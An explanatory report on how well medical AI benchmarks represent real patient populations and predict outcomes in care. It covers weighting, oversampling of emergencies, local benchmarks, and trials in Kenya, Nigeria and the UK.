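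People who never sought care leave no record. About one in ten US adults had no usual source of health care in 2024, according to Medical Xpress' *Most adults report source of usual health care in US in 2024* (2026). Some of them are healthy, and others can't afford a doctor or don't trust one. They may also be among the people most likely to ask a free chatbot. A company that tests its chatbot only on existing patients' messages will learn little about how it responds to someone who has ignored a lump for two years.

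### Measuring and correcting a mismatch

To measure a mismatch, the builder has to define a target, such as all the messages one service received last year, and compare its make-up with the benchmark's. In a hypothetical example, a platform has three departments and the builder takes 100 cases from each.

| Department | Share of traffic | Share of benchmark | Model's score | Weight per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
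| Dermatology | 60% | 33.3% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Internal medicine | 30% | 33.3% | 55% | 0.9 |
| Psychiatry | 10% | 33.3% | 30% | 0.3 |

About 27% of the cases would have to change department to match the traffic, because dermatology is 26.7 percentage points short and the other two departments combined are over by the same amount.

The benchmark's plain average gives each department equal importance:

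(45 + 55 + 30) ÷ 3 = 43.3

To estimate the score on the platform's real traffic, the builder multiplies each department's score by its share of traffic:

0.6 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 30 = 46.5

The difference of about three points can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model scores 42% in dermatology, 50% in internal medicine and 42% in psychiatry. Its plain average of 44.7% is higher than the first model's, but its traffic-weighted average of 44.4% is about two points lower. The first model would probably give better answers to the platform's typical patient, while the second would be a much better choice for a psychiatric service.

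Weighting makes the result less precise, because the score now depends heavily on the 100 dermatology cases and hardly at all on the 100 from psychiatry. Each case's weight is its department's share of traffic divided by its share of the benchmark. The effective number of cases is:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 300² ÷ 414 = 217

The 300 cases therefore estimate the traffic-weighted score about as precisely as 217 cases drawn at random in proportion to each department's traffic. If scores within each department typically vary by 25 points from case to case, the margin of error grows from about 2.8 points to 3.3. This increase is small, but it rises quickly when the weights are more uneven. If psychiatry had only two of the 300 cases, each would need a weight of 15, and together they would account for a tenth of the score.

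A builder who tries to match department, age and region jointly will soon find combinations with no cases. The usual solution is raking, which adjusts the weights to match the department totals, then the age totals, then the region totals, and repeats the cycle until all three roughly match.

Weighting corrects only the differences that the builder has measured. If all 100 dermatology cases have photos and half of the platform's real dermatology chats don't, giving dermatology more weight makes the photo cases count even more. Weighting also can't make up for a group that has no cases.

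### Rare but dangerous cases

Matching a service's traffic exactly would be a mistake if its worst errors involve rare cases. Suppose 1% of the messages to the urgent care chatbot are emergencies. A random sample of 300 messages would contain about three emergencies and would have a 5% chance of containing none. A chatbot that told everyone to stay at home would miss every emergency and still be right about 99% of messages.

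The team should oversample a type of case when mistakes could cause serious harm and a proportional sample would contain too few of those cases to measure the error rate. A rare condition that clears up by itself doesn't need to be oversampled. If a chatbot catches 90 of 100 emergencies, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

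Suppose the team combines those 100 emergencies with 200 ordinary messages, and the chatbot recommends hospital care for 90 of the emergencies and 20 of the ordinary messages.

| | Benchmark (300 cases) | Real traffic (10,000 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Others sent to hospital | 20 of 200 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Share of those sent who had an emergency | 82% | 8% |

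The first two rows carry over to real use if the cases are otherwise typical. The last row doesn't, because it depends on how common emergencies are. In practice, 11 in 12 of the people the chatbot sent to hospital wouldn't have needed to go, but someone who saw only the 82% would think it rarely sent people there unnecessarily. The team should therefore report the first two rates separately and calculate the third from the service's real traffic.

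The extra emergencies also need to come from the same kind of source as the other cases. If the emergencies come from hospital charts and the ordinary messages from chats, a model may tell them apart by their writing style and appear better at recognising danger than it is.

### Benchmarks that start from local needs

Some teams start with the needs of a particular community or hospital and collect cases that match them. Of the three studies below, only the Swiss one scores models on real patient records.

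For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote 7,606 short scenarios based on problems they meet at work, first at workshops and then online. The team sampled 507 of these from 12 categories, taking up to 46 from each. Only palliative care (18) and critical care (29) supplied fewer than 46. Because the categories have almost equal shares, newborn care counts as much as adult health in the average score, regardless of how often each comes up in a Kenyan clinic.

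Panels of Kenyan family doctors rated answers from five models and 51 local doctors without being told who had written them. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and o3, answered in July and August 2025 and have since been replaced. Their average scores for agreement with medical guidelines ranged from 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5, while the local doctors averaged 2.86.

The gap between the models and the doctors is large, but they had different tasks. Mwaniki and colleagues prompted the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare, while the doctors answered by hand as if advising a nurse. The doctors' typical answer was 100 words, and the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. More than half of the doctors had under a year's experience, which the team describes as realistic for Kenyan primary care. So the comparison may well represent the advice a nurse could get on an ordinary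 day, but it doesn't represent what an experienced Kenyan doctor knows. The team also tested only in English, although Kenyan patients and staff often mix languages. It had too few cases to compare the 12 categories reliably.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian benchmark called Samiksha. The team asked five civil-society organisations, four of which already ran health chatbots, what people want to know. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, including some that an American exam writer would be unlikely to think of. In one, a woman says a friend told her that wearing jeans at night makes it harder to have children. In another, the writer asks whether papaya leaves help with dengue.

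The data workers also translated 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each of the three languages, but Hamna and colleagues left all of these out of the scoring because many depended on missing earlier messages or named medicines and government schemes that didn't carry over to another region. The scored set is therefore local but contains no real patient messages, and the team found that its invented questions leaned towards requests for information and away from urgent problems. The examples given to the writers also influenced what they wrote, and several wrote about rat bites after seeing an example about snakebite.

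The writers were a narrow group aged 19 to 36. Nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. The questions about caring for older people therefore come from younger relatives, not from older people asking about their own health. Data workers from the same communities also did most of the grading, and they found accuracy hard to judge. Samiksha is better evidence about which answers such users find clear and helpful than about which answers are medically right.

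The Swiss study, *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), used de-identified French-language records from Lausanne University Hospital. The hospital couldn't send records to outside companies and had limited hardware, so the researchers tested six open models small enough to run on its own machines. The test is therefore representative of the models the hospital could actually use, which public leaderboards don't take into account.

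The models did very well at the simplest task, which was finding two odd sentences about a purple dinosaur that the researchers had hidden in real discharge letters. Llama 3.1 found them almost every time. The best model at finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy in real letters reached an F1 of only 0.35 out of 1. For ten neurology cases, the clinicians did not give any model's suggested diagnoses and treatments a "satisfied" rating.

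These results are a good reason for the hospital not to use those six models for such work. They don't show how much of the models' difficulty came from French, because the researchers didn't run the same tasks on English records, and small models may have struggled in any language. The records also came only from patients who had agreed to research use, and these patients may differ from the hospital's others.

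### What an imported test misses

In MedRealMM, doctors outscored the best model by 14 points in traditional Chinese medicine, the largest such lead in the benchmark. The leading models scored about as well in this specialty as in most others, and the gap comes from the doctors' unusually high scores. The models' scores alone would therefore not have revealed this weakness. The rubrics may explain some of the gap, but an English-language benchmark built around Western medicine would have missed it entirely because it would have contained neither the cases nor the doctors' replies.

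The right answer can also depend on local practice. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on ten fictional cases, with a neurosurgeon playing the patient in Japanese. Four models proposed the Western dose of t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, although the Japanese dose is about a third lower. Masuda and colleagues counted this as a critical mistake, but a rubric based on American guidelines would have given credit for it. Two of these four models were among the nine newer ones tested in June 2026. The best model, Claude Fable 5, made no critical mistakes and scored 87.4%.

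Translating an American benchmark wouldn't fix this, because the rubric would still contain the American dose. A local clinician has to check the criteria as well as the wording. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues warn that their MedRealMM findings don't transfer directly to other languages or platforms. Other platforms may request photos at different points, give doctors different reply templates or route patients differently.

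### What to report about the population

Readers can judge most of these mismatches if the builder publishes a short description of both the cases and the population they are meant to represent. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the urgent care chatbot. Where the source has no information, the entry should be "not recorded", because if the line is left out, readers can't tell whether the information was unavailable or the builder never considered it.

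| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Adults who message one urgent care service in England |
| Source and dates | The service's own chats, January to June 2026 |
| Patients | Age, sex and region for the cases and for all users; ethnicity not recorded |
| Complaints | Share of cases and share of traffic for each type of problem and level of urgency |
| Clinicians | 42 general practitioners and 15 nurses |
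| Setting | Text chat with optional photos and no physical examination |
| Languages | English only; 4% of chats were in other languages and are not included |
| Independence | 300 cases from 291 patients |
| Oversampling | 100 emergencies, compared with about 3 in a random sample |
| Scores | By group, with the number of cases; overall both unweighted and weighted by traffic, with the effective number of cases |
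| Known absences | People without internet access, and the 8% who left before a clinician replied |
| Next comparison with current traffic | January 2027 |

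## What a score says about performance in care

A test set can closely match a service's patients and still poorly predict what happens when people use the model. There is little direct evidence on whether tests built from real conversations and records predict this better than exam questions do, as their builders hope. To find out, researchers would need perhaps a dozen models, each with an exam score, a score on real cases and a measured result with patients. The main studies of actual use have each tested only one to three models.

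### Why BRIDGE scores are so far below exam scores

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) assembles 87 tasks in nine languages from existing clinical datasets. Of these, 68 use hospital notes or case reports and 19 use online consultations. Given instructions but no worked examples (zero-shot), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o shared the top score of 44.2 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The best of the 95 models in the later journal version scored 44.8, according to Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*.

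Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) took this to mean that the best model "handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks". But 44.8 isn't a share of tasks. An exam score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a model gets right, while BRIDGE's overall score is an average of 87 results that use different measures. The best zero-shot scores in the 2025 version varied enormously by type of task:

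| Type of task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | 69.5 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | 48.1 |
| Finding and labelling terms, such as symptoms | 46.2 |
| Summarising | 34.7 |
| Extracting events and their details | 30.6 |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

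Models did best when they could choose from a short list of labels, as in an exam. They did worst at assigning codes, which few doctors could do from memory either. Wu and colleagues did not include a human baseline, so nobody knows what a good doctor would score.

Five worked examples per task raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, so it must have lost some points without them because the prompt didn't show what the dataset's creators wanted. The scoring also treats an answer in the wrong format as invalid.

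The gap between 92 and 44 therefore doesn't measure how much clinical ability a model loses on real text. BRIDGE also has no data on what happened when anyone used these models in care, so it can't show which score better predicts performance there.

### Members of the public using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models alone and with people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a brain haemorrhage, gallstones and hay fever, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

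Between August and October 2024, the team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

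The transcripts help show where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out information the model needed. The first message was incomplete in this way in 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions in people's final answers were correct only slightly more often. On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points by the time the models had made their suggestions, and by at least 34 more between those suggestions and people's final answers.

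Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients didn't predict the results any better. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and had difficulty with different scenarios. These findings are evidence against relying on exams and simulation, but the study didn't include a benchmark made from real conversations, so it doesn't show whether one would predict the results better.

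The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more or less carefully. The drop from 95% may also be somewhat exaggerated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. People listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had an advantage. This scoring rule can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one, because the team scored both groups the same way. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

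### Clinicians using advice in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician types, and shows a green, yellow or red alert. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to one group or the other. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, a relative reduction of 16%. Treatment errors occurred in roughly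 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, a relative reduction of 13%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The benefit depended on more than the model. In the first month, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6%, and clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the other group would have. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark scores couldn't have predicted the change.

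Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial at the same clinics that was designed to measure patients' outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate instead suggested a benefit, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool more highly.

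Two weeks may have been too short for better decisions to affect patients' health, and many people with minor illnesses recover whatever their clinician does. The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

### Reviewers who saw the patient and reviewers who read the notes

Another possibility is that reviewers overrate the improvement because they see only what the clinician wrote. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. Health workers interviewed 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently, so the model's advice did not affect anyone's treatment. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without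 being told which was which.

The health workers said the tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The tool's feedback led the health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more real cases.

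For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written notes:

| Who rated the 59 patients' plans | Original plans with an error | Revised plans with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | 48% |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 90% |

The academic physicians saw a clear improvement where the treating physicians saw almost none. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics may have been right about the long-term benefit, since they had more training. The treating physicians may have known that the patient had come in for something else and was unlikely to take the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because their plans had received poor or sharply changed ratings, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other patients.

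This matters for benchmarks because nearly all their graders work from text alone, as the academics did.

### The argument about unstated assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that gaps like these come from assumptions that benchmark builders leave unstated. Some are task assumptions, which concern the conversation, for example that users will supply all the facts in one message. Researchers can test these by comparing real conversations with the benchmark. Others are outcome assumptions, which concern what happens beyond the conversation, for example that the patient will follow the advice. No benchmark can show whether these hold, because a test case ends when the model has answered.

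To show how much each kind can matter, they split the drop in Bean and colleagues' study into steps:

| What the score measures | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Model's answer to one message in the user's words | 83% | 12 points |
| Model's answer after a conversation with the user | 64% | 19 points |
| User's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

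On this account, a better benchmark could have revealed the first 31 points of the drop, but finding the other 30 required a study with people. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the division of the 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order of the steps. The other 30 points are what remains of the drop, so they include any unfairness in the scoring, such as the difference in how many conditions people and models listed. The half-and-half result comes from one study, and the authors don't expect it to hold everywhere.

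Some of their other evidence is weaker. They count the 2024 study by Hager and colleagues as an example of deployment, but it tested models on old hospital records, and no clinician used the models' answers. They also cite a 2026 audit by Tiller and colleagues, which covers the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers, not how people act on them. The central argument doesn't depend on either study.

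Real material removes some assumptions and leaves others:

| Assumption behind a high score | What real conversations and records do about it |
|---|---|
| Patients write clearly and use medical terms | Remove it, if the builder keeps the original wording |
| Charts are short, tidy and consistent | Remove it, if the model has to search the whole chart |
| Every relevant fact is available at the start | Remove part of it, since a clinician may already have asked the useful questions |
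| The patient will answer the model's questions | Leave it, because the old messages answer someone else's |
| The patient will understand the advice and follow it | Leave it |
| A clinician will accept good advice and reject bad advice | Leave it |
| Answers that graders prefer lead to better health | Leave it, unless the builder links answers to outcomes |
| The software will respond in time to be useful | Leave it |

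The assumption about clinicians did not hold in either African setting. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged about 92% of a sample of red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of them. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that matched the physician's plan.

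Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark builders publish a short form, called a BenchmarkCard, that states who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, and whether the test treats the model's answer as the final decision. A hospital could then mark which of these conditions hold in its own clinics. The form takes very little effort to complete, but nobody has yet shown that it changes what hospitals buy.

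### Why benchmarks are still needed

Wu and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that trials are slow and expensive, can't cover every use, and can't keep up with the release of new models. The BRIDGE team tested 52 models on 87 tasks with three styles of prompt, for a total of 13,572 experiments. Testing each model with a group as large as the AI group in the Kenyan trial would take about 244,000 patients, not counting controls. By the time the Kenyan results came out in 2026, OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-4o with better models.

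Raman and colleagues accept that benchmarks are necessary, so the disagreement is about how much to rely on the scores. Dropping a model that does badly on a relevant benchmark is reasonable, since a model that can't answer when given all the facts is unlikely to do better when some are missing. Using scores to choose between two good models is harder to justify. In Bean and colleagues' study, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions on its own, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the most in their final answers. The differences in use could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the top model on a benchmark will also be the best in a clinic.

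A real-case benchmark is probably better than an exam for screening AI models for most clinical uses, because it removes at least some of the assumptions built into an exam. This argument is based only on the design of the tests, and someone still needs to check it against patient outcomes.

### Silent running, then a trial

After using a benchmark to choose two or three models, a service can run them on live cases and record their advice without showing it to patients or clinicians. Penda did this for clinicians in the comparison group, calling it "shadow mode", so that the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared.

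Silent running can show whether a model's warnings correspond to real errors. Across both groups at Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red diagnosis signal and 21% of those that ended with a green one. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour, so those signals did not help identify mistakes. Running at full traffic can also expose technical faults. Penda discovered only after launch that responses slowed badly when many clinicians used the tool at once.

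For the urgent care chatbot, silent running would mean drafting a reply to every incoming message while a clinician answered the patient as usual. This would include the short, abandoned and confusing chats that the benchmark's filters remove. The team would need to decide beforehand what to do if the chatbot flags an emergency that the clinician has missed. Someone should probably review those disagreements within minutes, even though the chatbot's drafts could then affect some patients' care.

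Silent running can't show how people react to the AI's advice, because nobody sees it. For tools that advise clinicians, the Nigerian design is a fairly safe next step, since staff respond to the AI but another doctor treats the patient. For a public chatbot, the team could repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment with its own users and scenarios. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers another intermediate step, intended to capture how one decision affects later ones. A simulator would still need checking against real users.

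The next step is a trial. If the tool advises clinicians, it is usually better to randomise clinicians than patients, because clinicians may apply what they learn from the tool to later patients. This seems to have happened at Penda, where the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. If the tool is a patient-facing chatbot, the team can randomise patients.

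The trial's size depends mainly on how common the bad outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, the usual formula gives:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800 patients per group

That is more than twice the size of the groups in the Kenyan trial, and randomising clinicians would increase that number further. A smaller trial can still measure more common outcomes, such as how many people follow the chatbot's advice or go to hospital unnecessarily.

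If the provider replaces the model after the trial, the team can rerun the benchmark and repeat the silent running within weeks. Similar results would support keeping the service open. But if the new model asks different questions or words its advice differently, it may change what patients do, and the team would need to test it with people again.
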